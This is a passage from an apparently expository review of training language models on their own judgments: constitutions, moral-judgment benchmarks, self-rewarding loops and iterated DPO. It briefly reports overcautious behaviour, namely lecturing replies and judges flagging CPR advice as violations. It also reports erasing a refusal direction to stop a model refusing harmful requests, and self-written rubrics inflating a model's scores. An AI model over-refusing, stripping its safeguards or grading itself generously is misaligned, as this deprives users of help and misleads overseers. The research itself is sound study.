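The noise in the first assumption sets the ceiling described earlier, which depends on ρ. Young defines ρ² as the share of the variation in true quality that the network's representations capture. If they capture 64% of it, ρ is 0.8, and choosing between two replies gives at most 80% of the possible gain. The proof covers one choice between two replies, and Young asserts without proof that the result extends to trained policies in general.

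A separate limit is that even if a network represents a value perfectly, there may be no constitution that activates the right direction. Kundu and colleagues found something like this with an AI's insistence on its own identity. When their reward models judged answers by what is good for humanity, they preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, possibly because this trait has only a tenuous link to human welfare. Principles that named the traits did slightly better overall, with the same prompts, replies and judge.

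Young argues that some constitutions will activate a direction opposed to the true values and make the policy worse, because pretraining data also contains text that endorses cruelty and deception. An instruction to pick the more harmful reply would presumably do this, but Young is more worried about innocent wording, such as a principle that favors authenticity or "not being preachy". However, one of Bai and colleagues' principles warned against preachy replies while also asking for the less harmful one, and they thought such wording improved the model. Developers can't predict a principle's effect just by reading it, so they have to test how it changes the outputs.

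In an appendix, Young extends the model to several values at once. If the directions for helpfulness and harmlessness are 60 degrees apart, a third of all directions in their plane improve both, but only a sixth do if they are 120 degrees apart. Most other directions improve one value and worsen the other, as happened when Llama 3-8B became safer and less helpful.

### Does a constitution point near the true values?

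Young argues that the generation direction w contains little about values because most pretraining text has nothing to do with them. Young also assumes that ⟨v_c, v*⟩ is close to 1, because the constitution is used to ask the model about values directly. Together these imply a large gap, but the assumption about the constitution is much of what Young needs to show. The argument about w also fits raw pretrained models better than the policies most developers start from, which have already been trained on human preferences.

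Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) provide a rough check in *C3AI*. They gave Llama-3-8B one of 185 principles at a time and had it choose between two replies in 1,800 conversations where people's choices were known. On average, it agreed with people 57.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In conversations about harm, it averaged 56.4% and reached 61.6% with the best principles.

These rates can be converted into Young's terms if the representations follow a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction. The agreement rate is then 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is ⟨v_c, v*⟩ and both vectors have length 1. The good constitution in the example has an r of 0.95, so it would agree with the true values on 90% of pairs. An agreement rate of 56.4% corresponds to an r of 0.20, and 61.6% to 0.36.

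These figures are probably too low, because people's choices are an imperfect measure of true values. If people chose the truly better reply only 75% of the time, and their mistakes were unrelated to the judge's, the best principles would have an r of about 0.67. Many of the 185 principles also had little to do with harm, and larger judges may do better. Still, this judge's results support a positive correlation, but not the near-perfect one that Young assumes.

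A weak correlation may be enough for training. Kyrychenko and colleagues trained a Llama-3-8B model on choices guided by Anthropic's principles. Its score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) rose from 0.45 to 0.58, or to 0.68 with 15 selected principles. It also became less likely to refuse harmless requests. But the replies it trained on came from an existing dataset, so the model may have improved partly by imitating them.

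Another copy of Llama-3-8B compared the trained model with the original on one principle at a time, and the trained model won only 46% of comparisons. It won more often on principles about avoiding something, such as aggression (63%), than on broad positive ones, such as putting humanity first (25%). This pattern is only suggestive, because the evaluator's judgments match people's only slightly more often than chance.

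In practice, a constitution's direction depends on the judge as well as the text, although Young's notation implies that the text alone determines it. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) had six models apply the same principles to the same pairs of replies. When two models judged that a principle applied, they favored the same reply about 73% of the time. A single model agreed with itself on repeated runs 81% of the time, so random variation explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it.

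Combining principles adds ambiguity. When Clifford and colleagues gave a judge a list of principles, its verdict matched a simple majority vote over the individual principles only 73% of the time. A list doesn't specify which principle wins when two conflict, so the judge has to resolve the conflict using its own background preferences. Language models had derived these principles from preference data, and many were vague. More careful wording raised the match to 78%.

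### The evidence that Young cites

Young's paper contains no new experiments and relies on earlier findings. The most important comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They found that erasing one direction from a chat model's activations, a method Chacón Menke and Tan later used, stops the model from refusing harmful requests. The same direction exists in base models, which have had no safety training. This supports the idea that pretraining teaches models to distinguish harmful from harmless.

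But a refusal direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones, whereas a judge has to distinguish between two replies to the same request. A signal that depends only on the request adds nothing to the covariance. The direction may also be only part of what models represent about harm. Llama models could still criticize harmful answers after it was removed, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates separate refusal directions for different sets of prompts and argues that a single direction doesn't fully explain refusal.

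Young supports the claim that larger models encode values better by citing Lee and colleagues, and reports that alignment fell by 4% and then by another 11% as the judge got smaller. These figures measure how often the judge agreed with people about summaries of Reddit posts, which is weak evidence of how well a model grasps right and wrong.

### Values with a right amount

Young acknowledges that the explanation also fails for qualities where the best amount is in the middle, such as assertiveness, formality and level of detail. Warmth in an apology is another such quality. Suppose the ideal reply from the online shop has a warmth of 3 on some scale and the policy's replies average 1. A judge that always prefers the warmer draft improves the policy until the average reaches about 3, and then makes it worse. Even while the average is improving, replies that were already too warm become more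 common.

More of such a quality is sometimes better and sometimes worse. The covariance condition still holds at each moment, but the sign of the covariance depends on the policy's current behavior. Harmlessness can be like this too, since Bai and colleagues' overtrained models lectured and reassured people who needed neither. A principle against overreaction helps counter this, but someone has to read the outputs to know when it is needed.

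### Norms that pretraining rarely covers

If the hypothesis is right, self-feedback should fail for norms that are rare in pretraining data, because a constitution can't bring out what the model never learned. Young recommends human feedback for such cases, including new ethical dilemmas, norms specific to one culture, and values that changed after pretraining. Young also suggests that pretraining knowledge is enough for 95% of cases, but gives no data for that number.

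A judge that lacks the norm would still give verdicts, probably by applying the nearest norm it has learned, so the lack might not be apparent. Suppose the shop opens in a place where customers find an explicit apology from a stranger embarrassing. A judge trained mostly on English text may keep preferring explicit apologies, and training on its verdicts would then make the replies worse for these customers.

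Young treats the constitution only as a way to retrieve values, but a developer can also write a missing norm into it. This works well for a precise rule about refunds, which the judge can simply read and apply. It is harder for a norm such as "be respectful in the way local customers expect", because the judge still has to rely on its pretraining for what "respectful" means.

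## Checking whether the judge is better than the policy on values

The experiments with written principles mostly concern replies that nearly everyone would call harmful, such as instructions for getting into a neighbor's wifi. Many judgments about values are more contested, such as whether a shop should waive a deadline for a grieving customer. Researchers could adapt the filtering test to measure a gap on these judgments. They would sample several replies per prompt, have the same model score them, and have people or experts rate every reply without seeing the scores. No published study seems to have done this, so the evidence for or against a gap on values is indirect.

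### Why checking is not clearly easier

A developer can check a program by running it, which takes far less skill than writing it, but no comparable test can settle whether a reply is fair. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, used a formal check for one part of the problem. A model extracted moral dilemmas from four classic novels and encoded the two competing duties in each as logical statements. A solver then confirmed for 156 of 185 dilemmas that no action could satisfy both duties. But the check didn't establish which duty mattered more, which anyone answering the dilemma has to decide.

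Writing a good answer to a question about values and judging one both require the model to identify who is affected and weigh their interests. A model that hasn't learned a local norm will break it as the policy and then approve the result as the judge.

There are still reasons to expect a gap. Davidson and colleagues note that learning to tell two kinds of output apart is generally easier than learning the whole distribution of outputs. The judge also evaluates a finished reply, while the policy has to choose each word before the later ones are written. And the judge's prompt is explicitly about values, while the customer's email is about a parcel. This difference in prompts may matter most, but a developer could remove it without training by telling the policy to consider those values too.

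### Three yardsticks for "better"

The gap formula requires a quality score for each reply, and for values there are at least three ways to define one. One is majority opinion, or how many people approve of the reply. Another is how well the reply satisfies an expert rubric, a list of criteria that specialists such as moral philosophers think a good answer should meet. A third is how closely the reply follows the developer's principles for how the model should behave.

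Suppose a customer asks to return a coat two days late because of a funeral. Most people might prefer a reply that accepts the return. A philosopher's rubric might reward a reply that weighs compassion against fairness to customers who met the deadline. The shop's principles might forbid exceptions, so the best reply would be a kind refusal. Feedback from a judge that favors leniency would then make the policy model better by the majority's standard but worse by the shop's.

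*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) uses a language model to extract principles from people's preference labels, and its results show how far such standards can diverge. When GPT-4o applied principles extracted from one group's labels, it agreed with 77% of that group's labels but only 38% of another group's. In the pairwise formula, 2q − 1 is 0.54 for the first group and −0.24 for the second. If those rates held for a policy's own outputs, the same verdicts would make the policy better for the first group and worse for the second.

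The developer's principles also reflect somebody's opinion. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* points out that a judge extends the judgment of whoever chose its principles, whether the designers or a representative outside body.

### Majority opinion when people disagree

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compares the verdicts of people and ten language models on 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. People had made 51,776 judgments of whether the behavior was acceptable, and each model gave as many verdicts per dilemma as people had. The share of "acceptable" verdicts from GPT models differed from the human share by 25 percentage points on average, and the share from Claude models differed by 28. The models came close when people largely agreed, but on the most divided dilemmas the GPT models were off by about 34 points.

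Part of this pattern comes from the measure. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would be off by 5 points when 95% of people agree and by 45 points when 55% do, so a large difference on divided dilemmas doesn't show that a model picks the wrong side. However, the models often defaulted to "acceptable" on those dilemmas, which suggests a fixed bias toward that answer more than knowledge of what most people think.

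The models also mentioned a narrower range of values. Their ten most common values made up 82% of all their mentions, compared with 35% for people. Autonomy alone accounted for 22% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. A judge that relies so heavily on autonomy may miss differences between drafts that matter to people for other reasons. Russo and colleagues improved the models' match with human judgments by 64%, but they did so by giving the models sets of values sampled from people's explanations.

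### Judging creative writing

Judging writing is another test of whether models share people's preferences. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts, including stories, poems and speeches. It excludes texts with factual or serious grammatical errors and pairs that differed greatly in length. Trained annotators scored the texts for creativity, style and emotional effect, and the benchmark includes only pairs for which at least two of three annotators preferred the same text.

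Fourteen language models used as judges without special training agreed with the annotators 53.9% of the time on average. If half of a policy's texts are good, a judge with that accuracy raises the share of good texts by two percentage points when it picks one text from each pair. The best judge, Doubao 1.5 Pro, reached 68.7% on the English pairs, which would raise the share by about nine points. OpenAI's o3 picked the text that the annotators liked less in 58% of the Chinese pairs, so its verdicts would push a policy away from their taste. Models that reasoned before the verdict did no better overall.

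Reward models that wrote out their reasoning seemed to do much better, but the 81.8% accuracy that Ying and colleagues give for them is one model's English result. Another of the same size scored only 57% in English, and the three models of this kind averaged about 65% over both languages. They had also been trained specifically to judge preferences, so even the best result doesn't show what an ordinary policy could do with its own verdicts.

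All the texts came from a pool of 20 models, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well any judge ranks its own drafts. But it gives a reason to distrust model ratings of creative work, including GPT-4o's preference for the short stories Qwen3-8B wrote after training on its own verdicts.

### Criteria written by philosophers and by models

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) reports the most encouraging result for self-feedback on values. It uses MoReBench, a set of dilemmas, each with 10 to 30 criteria written by professional philosophers. Models usually write an open-ended analysis, which another model checks against these criteria. Zhu and Lazar instead asked models to write the criteria themselves, then checked how much of the philosophers' content the models' lists captured on 100 dilemmas.

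| Model | Score of its open-ended answer | Captured by its list of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

The models evidently know of moral considerations that their answers leave out. A judge that compared drafts using its own list of such considerations might prefer the drafts that covered more of them.

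But the difference between the columns is not a generation–verification gap, because a list can include every consideration, even those that don't fit the line of argument an answer has to follow. The models also wrote many criteria that the philosophers didn't, and a longer list has more chances to match. A model with 3 billion parameters came suspiciously close to Gemini 2.5 Pro, within three points. Some criteria may be so general that they fit almost any dilemma. The researchers could test this by scoring each list against a different dilemma.

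The philosophers' criteria had problems too. Zhu and Lazar found that 44% were too specific by the benchmark's own rules. GPT-5.4 rewrote those, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the changes. After this, the average score of 13 models' open-ended answers rose from 70.9% to 89.3%, about as high as the best lists had scored on the original criteria. Much of the apparent gap may therefore come from how the philosophers worded their criteria. The new wording also made the test easier for all the models, and even Gemma 3 4B scored 89%.

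Zhu and Lazar also matched 5,181 pairs of human and model criteria that made similar points, then scored the same answers against both. The answers met 81.4% of the human criteria and 89.4% of the models'. If developers let a policy write its own rubric, it could look better than it would by an expert's criteria, even when the moral points are nearly the same.

### The developer's principles

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow their developers' published rules. GPT-4.1 wrote test prompts for each rule, and each model answered them and judged its own answers. Anthropic's model judged itself compliant in 82% of cases, OpenAI's in 76% and Google's in 64%.

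A judge has to reject some outputs before it can improve a policy, and these models rejected between 18% and 36% of theirs. But their verdicts sometimes followed a rule's wording and defeated its purpose. One OpenAI rule required the model to prevent imminent harm and give only generic safety advice. Judges marked answers that explained how to perform CPR as violations, although CPR could have saved the person's life. A policy trained on those verdicts would follow the rule's wording more closely and be less useful in an emergency.

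The judge also saw the rule with examples of good and bad answers, while the policy saw only the user's prompt. The rejections could come from this extra information more than from any advantage of judging over writing.

### Verdicts that change with the question

A judge's verdicts carry less information about quality if they depend on irrelevant details. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, asked four models who was at fault in 2,939 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum. They then changed the text without changing the conflict. Trivial edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as the models' normal randomness would. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%.

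Changing the instructions had similar effects. On unedited stories, asking for the explanation before the verdict flipped 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions to the system prompt flipped 22.5%. Reasoning models were also sensitive to such changes.

In a training loop, the policy and the judge usually see the same version of the story. If the wording makes the model blame the wrong person, it may write drafts with that mistake and then approve them. Swapping the order of two drafts won't correct this. Asking the judge to assess several versions of the story might help, because some of its errors would then differ.

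The largest change came when van Nuenen and Sachdeva removed the instructions and let the models respond freely. The share of replies that blamed only the narrator fell from 38% to 9%, and the models mostly offered support and practical advice. The two roles therefore differ, and it looks as though the models can identify when the narrator is at fault but leave it out of their free replies to be polite. The result doesn't show which role is better, though, because van Nuenen and Sachdeva didn't treat any verdict as correct.

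*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Haonan Huang, 2026) separated models' opinions from their answering habits, using 1.35 million trials across 20 moral dilemmas and ten recent models. A model that answers yes to "do you approve?" should answer no to "do you oppose?" Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended thinking often failed this test because it favored the word "no" and whichever option came last. GPT-5.6-Luna with reasoning turned off seemed almost unbiased on the same test, but further tests showed that it strongly favored the affirmative verdict, whatever label stood for it. Developers who only swap the order of the options would miss this bias.

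Huang also had the models state their decisions in their own words, and another model recorded which course of action they chose. These decisions closely tracked the models' separate ratings of how acceptable each course was, with a median correlation of 0.87. This is mild evidence against a gap between what the models write and how they judge. However, the prompts already described both courses, so the models didn't have to come up with a good one.

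### Stated values and actual choices

*Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction between stated and revealed preferences, which comes from economics, to language models. A model's stated preferences are those it expresses when asked in general terms, and its revealed preferences are those its choices show. If a model endorses honesty but chooses to deceive, training on its stated values could improve its behavior.

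*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin et al., 2026) found such a mismatch in ten models. The models answered a standard questionnaire about ten basic values, including benevolence and security, and chose among actions in 15,000 questions based on Reddit posts seeking advice. Across the ten values, the questionnaire scores and the choices correlated at 0.32, compared with 0.41 for human participants.

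This leaves room for improvement only if the models' stated values are a better guide than their choices. The models' average choices correlated at 0.99 with people's average choices, while their questionnaire scores correlated at 0.91. Making the models act on their stated values might therefore make their choices slightly worse by the standard of human opinion.

Another experiment in the same study gives weak support for a gap. Four models averaged 88.7% accuracy at picking the action that best expressed a named value. They did worse when told to answer as a person who held that value. The largest average drop was 3.9 points, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. So the models recognized the right action somewhat more reliably than they chose it in character. But both tasks were multiple choice, so the models wrote no replies of their own.

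The size of the mismatch also depends on how researchers ask the questions. Another paper called *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values with what they chose in dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to prefer one value in every pair, the correlation between its ranking and its choices was about 0.2. When it could also answer that the values were equal or that it depended, the correlation rose to about 0.7. Forcing an answer had mixed weak preferences with firm ones, which explains some of the apparent mismatch.

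### A model that judged its own moral arguments

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues came closest to testing this directly. They trained Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google, on the dilemmas from the novels. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned ethical viewpoint, such as utilitarianism. The same model, updated throughout training, then compared every pair of arguments in both orders, and the arguments that the model preferred received higher rewards.

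The judge was reasonably good at this task. On a separate set of human-written arguments, it agreed with people on 78.5% of the pairs where it gave the same verdict in both orders. The table shows how the model did on other moral tests before training, with and without four worked examples in its prompt, and after training.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Untrained, with four examples |
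|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sides with the narrator whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | no comparable run |

Training made the model more decisive but not wiser. The model used words such as "must" and "should" more often, hedged less and got slightly worse at interpreting fables. The four examples alone made its verdicts more consistent than training did, but they also made it much more likely to accept the user's framing.

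The experiment doesn't rule out a generation–verification gap on values, because the judge rewarded good arguments rather than good conclusions. The assigned viewpoint may also have made the eight arguments differ more in style than in substance. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained only one size of model and ran each setup once. Still, a developer can't assume that training a policy with a judge that recognizes good arguments will improve the policy's moral judgment.

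### Giving the policy the same principles

In most experiments with written principles, the judge received principles that the policy didn't. Under the latent value hypothesis, the principles bring out knowledge the model already has, so they might do the same in the policy's prompt. The decisive control is therefore to give both roles the same principles. If the policy then writes replies as good as those the judge selects, the loop only trains the policy to write as it would with the principles in its prompt.

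Suppose half of the shop's replies follow its principles by default, and a judge given those principles picks the better reply in 70% of mixed pairs, where only one reply follows them. When the policy also has the principles in its prompt, it follows them 70% of the time. Its remaining mistakes are harder to spot, so the judge is now right on only 60% of mixed pairs.

| Policy sees the principles | Judge picks one of two replies | Replies that follow the principles |
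|---|---|---|
| No | No | 50% |
| No | Yes | 60% |
| Yes | No | 70% |
| Yes | Yes | 74% |

The principles alone add 20 points when the policy can see them, and the judge then adds only four. A developer who looked only at the first two rows would credit the judge with ten. After a full training run, the developer should compare the trained policy with the untrained one that has the principles in its prompt. Training may still be worthwhile if the two perform equally well, because the trained policy doesn't need the long prompt.

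*Reflect* (2026) comes close to this control, though it doesn't retrain the model. The models already had the constitution in their prompts when they wrote the baseline replies. Further reasoning guided by the principles cut violations on one dataset from 47.3% to 13.3% for a Claude model, from 7.7% to 3.5% for a GPT model and from 4.0% to 2.9% for a Mistral model. So the models applied the principles better with further reasoning than with the prompt alone. But a policy could do some of this reasoning before it answers, so a strict control would also give the policy and the judge the same amount of thinking.

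Some evidence suggests that prompts are less effective for long lists of values. When Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of 16 values into its prompt, the model's choices often matched the ranking less well than they did without it. They cite earlier work in which prompting improved the match by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six. Training might succeed where such prompts fail, as long as the judge can apply the long list better than the policy can.

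*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) tested whether models change their choices in dilemmas when the prompt names the values behind each option. Larger models and those with alignment training generally did so less often. If the same is true when they write, stating the principles may add little for these models, whether as judge or as policy.

### When people split 55 to 45

A judge that always correctly identifies the majority view can still have an unwelcome effect. Suppose 55% of people think the shop should accept the late coat and 45% think it should apply the deadline to everyone. The policy starts by writing each kind of reply half the time. Whenever a pair contains one of each, the judge picks the lenient reply, and after each round the policy learns to reproduce the mix of selected replies.

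| Rounds | Lenient replies | Average approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 75% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 94% | 54.4% |
| 3 | over 99% | 55.0% |

Average approval rises by only five points, but the strict reply almost disappears. No policy could score above 55% approval, so this would be a complete success as measured by the relative gap. The policy gets much worse by the measure Russo and colleagues used, because the difference between its share of lenient replies and the share of people who favor leniency grows from 5 points to 45.

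A judge whose labels reflected the split would do less damage. With a label of 0.55 to 0.45, the lenient reply scores about 0.2 higher. A policy that starts at 50% lenient replies then ends at 55% if β is 1, which matches public opinion, but at 88% if β is 0.1. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), the best policy without any KL penalty always gives the highest-scoring reply, however small its lead.

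The match at a β of 1 also depends on where the policy starts. A policy that starts with 20% lenient replies would end at only 23%, and one that starts with 80% would end at 83%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that this distortion comes from using the starting policy as a reference, and that stopping early reduces it but can't remove it.

Overconfident labels cause a separate problem. If the judge gives the lenient reply a probability of 0.99, training with a β of 1 moves an evenly split policy to giving that reply 99% of the time. Bai and colleagues limited their judge's probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which would stop the policy at 60%. Real judges may well need such a limit, because models often default to one verdict on questions that divide people.

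Whether the policy should reflect the split depends on what it is used for. If a shop wants one return rule for everyone, it makes sense to train the model to follow the majority every time. In a model that gives moral advice, the same training would hide a view that nearly half of people hold.

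## Repeating the loop and knowing when to stop

If the judge never changes, repeating the loop only pushes the policy further towards the outputs that the judge already accepts most often. The judge must therefore improve too if gains are to continue for many rounds. In strict self-feedback this could happen as a side effect, because using the latest checkpoint as both policy and judge changes the judge slightly each round.

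A judge could improve by making fewer random errors when applying the same standards, which would mainly make the loop faster. Its standards could also move closer to what people want, so that it no longer rates a false promise as kind, and this would change the loop's end result.

### Training both roles at once

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tried to improve Llama 2 70B, a base model now several generations old, at both answering and judging. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 answers from Open Assistant, a public dataset of replies that people wrote and ranked, and on 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, they fine-tuned a model on the answers alone, had it write a short justification and a score out of 5 for human-written replies, and kept the evaluations that matched the human ranking.

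In each round of the loop, a separate model, Llama 2-Chat, wrote new prompts. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt and scored every answer three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair. DPO on 3,964 of these pairs produced the second model, which labeled 6,942 pairs to train the third. Yuan and colleagues count the initial fine-tuning as iteration 1, so their three iterations include only two rounds of self-feedback.

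| | Iteration 1 (human data) | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Natural Questions accuracy | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

The win rate doubled, but the answers also more than doubled in length, and the win rate isn't corrected for that. If GPT-4, the evaluator, favors long answers as the judge does, the win rate could rise even where people would see no improvement. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each answer, and preferred the later models. This makes it less likely that the gain comes only from GPT-4's biases, but the sample is small, and people often prefer long answers too.

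The model's AlpacaEval results on math and logic questions did not improve, and its accuracy on GSM8K and trivia fell slightly. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has, and that the Open Assistant data contained few reasoning tasks. The judge's instructions may also have contributed, because they tell it to award points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and none of the five points explicitly requires a correct answer.

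### Did the judge improve?

The judge's agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7% over the two rounds, although the loop added no new examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues think this happened because a model that gets better at following instructions also gets better at following judging instructions. If half of a policy's answers are good and the judge picks one from each pair, the pairwise formula gives a gain of 14.4 points at 78.7% accuracy and 15.9 points at 81.7%. So even if the improvement in judging is real, it makes each round only slightly more productive.

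The pattern may not be real, because the test had only 541 examples and steps of one or two points could be chance. A related measure, how often people ranked an answer first when the judge gave it full marks, rose from 41.5% to 44.3% and then fell to 43.2%. The test also used answers written by people, so it doesn't show whether the judge got better at ranking the policy's own drafts. A more direct test would filter the final model's answers with each version of the judge and compare the gaps.

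Human data improved the judge far more than the loop did. The model agreed with people 65.1% of the time before it was trained on the 1,630 judging examples, which raised agreement by nearly 14 points. When Yuan and colleagues left those examples out, the judge gave most answers a 4, which produced only 541 usable pairs in one round and 429 in the next. The loop still improved the policy, but much less, and we can't tell how much of that difference came from the worse judge and how much from having fewer pairs to train on.

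Yuan and colleagues also used an outside model to help decide when to stop each round. They saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and had Claude 2, a different company's model, compare each checkpoint's answers with those of the previous one. The preference labels still came from the model being trained.

The rejected answers also mattered. When Yuan and colleagues added 11,254 answers with full marks to the fine-tuning data, without any rejected answers, the resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the starting model and lost 30%.

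### How the gap closes

Song and colleagues repeated their filtering procedure on GSM8K with four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. In each round, the latest model wrote solutions, gave a reasoned verdict on each, and trained on those it accepted. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for all four sizes. On MATH, a harder benchmark, the same drop took four rounds.

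The judging format affected how long the gap lasted. When the 7B model judged by the probability of "Correct", the gap disappeared after one round. Song and colleagues found that this format pushes accuracy on individual problems sharply up or down, while reasoned verdicts change accuracy on most problems only a little at a time.

Part of the first-round improvement in the 7B and 14B models came from the formatting effect mentioned earlier. Song and colleagues detected it by scoring the solutions twice, once accepting answers only in the required format and once accepting them wherever they appeared. The two scores differed before training but agreed after the first round. A developer who uses only the strict score will overestimate how much the policy learned from the judge's feedback.

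When the gap is zero, the policy may still make mistakes, but the judge no longer separates them from the good outputs. This happened in the refund example once most of the faulty replies were persuasive.

### What the policy loses along the way

Song and colleagues also measured pass@k, which is how often a model finds at least one right answer in k attempts. From round to round, it rose for small k but fell for large k, so the models were losing some right answers they used to find occasionally.

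A hypothetical pair of math problems shows how both can happen. Suppose a policy solves the first problem in 60% of attempts and the second in 5%. Training raises the first rate to 90%, but the judge scores a common wrong answer to the second problem above the correct one, so the second rate falls to 0.5%. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from about 33% to 45%. But the chance of solving the second problem at least once in 50 attempts falls from 92% to 22%, which leaves later rounds with few correct solutions to select.

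To find the cause, Song and colleagues retrained the 7B model with other judges. Success over many attempts declined when the 72B model was the judge, but not when true labels were used. Training a model on a selection of its own outputs therefore doesn't have to reduce their variety. The loss comes from wrong answers that the judge accepts, and even a judge ten times the size of the trained model accepted enough of them to cause it.

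### A decline in the third round

Developers can also use DPO to judge replies without a judging prompt. In DPO, a reply's implied reward depends on how much training has changed its probability, so a developer can score any reply by comparing its probability under the trained model with its probability under the starting checkpoint. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, used this score to continue training two DPO-trained models. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 replies, and the best- and worst-scoring ones became a new preference pair.

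Chen and colleagues subtracted a length penalty because without it the preferred replies were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. They also mixed some of the original preference data into each round. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for this method and for a prompted judge that scores replies from 0 to 5.

| Model and judge | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
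|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, score from DPO | 12.7% | 19.0% | 20.7% | 14.0% |
| Zephyr 7B, prompted judge | 12.7% | 15.4% | 14.1% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, score from DPO | 18.2% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 20.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted judge | 18.2% | 20.3% | 21.8% | 16.9% |

With the score from DPO, both models lost most of their gains in the third round. Llama 3 with the prompted judge ended up below its starting point.

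One possible explanation is that the DPO score carries its mistakes from one round into the next. In each round, it compares the latest checkpoint with the one before, so by the third round the score mostly reflects what the second round's labels changed. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the prompted judge works differently and Llama 3 got worse with that judge too. Chen and colleagues used the same prompts in every round and suspect that new ones would help, but they didn't test this.

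Too much training may also have caused the models to decline, whatever the quality of the labels. When Chen and colleagues trained Zephyr on the original preference data for two more rounds, without any self-labeling, its win rate rose to 13.4% and then fell to 5.0%. Llama 3 did not decline in the same test. A drop in quality is a good reason to go back to an earlier checkpoint, but it doesn't prove the judge has stopped working.

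### A proof about confidence

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to explain mathematically why several rounds can succeed where one fails. Their reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to a whole reply. The theory describes repeated sharpening, because the model never reads a judging prompt or writes a verdict.

The result depends on the model's initial confidence. Fu and colleagues measure this with the coverage coefficient from the theory of sharpening, here written κ, treating the model's most likely reply as the best one. If a model is 90% sure of each word in a 100-word reply, the whole reply has a probability of about 1 in 38,000, so κ would be about 38,000.

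They prove a lower bound on how often a single update from n sampled examples fails, meaning that the updated model gives its favorite reply a probability of at most one half. The threshold is one half because greedy decoding can miss a favorite reply with a lower probability. In the hardest cases, the share of prompts on which the update fails is at least about √(κ/n), ignoring factors that depend on the class of models. If κ is about as large as n, one update fails on a substantial share of prompts however the developer designs it.

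For T rounds, they prove an upper limit on the share of prompts where the model gives its favorite reply a probability of at most 1 − δ. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, it is:

(1 / (γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here c is the lowest probability the model assigns to its most likely reply on any prompt in any round, and γ measures the lead of the most likely reply over the second most likely. The term containing κ shrinks exponentially as T grows. Fu and colleagues conclude that repetition lets a model overcome a weak start.

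The formula supports this less than it seems to. Because c also covers the starting model, κ is at most 1/c, and √κ is at most 1/√c. The term that shrinks is therefore never larger than the one that stays, so extra rounds can at most halve the limit. A weak start still counts against the model through c.

Even a stronger version of the theorem would be about confidence, not quality. Suppose the shop's model gives a curt reply a probability of 40% and two kind replies 30% each. If each round squares these probabilities and rescales them, as the exact update does when β is 1, the curt reply reaches 98% in four rounds, which is a success by the theory's definition.

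Under this kind of reward, the replies also stay in their original order of likelihood, unless errors in training disturb it. A prompted judge, however, can rank a kind reply above a more probable curt one, and Yuan and colleagues relied on that ability. The theory therefore doesn't explain their results, and it can't show whether a judge's standards improve.

### Closed loops and true labels on logic puzzles

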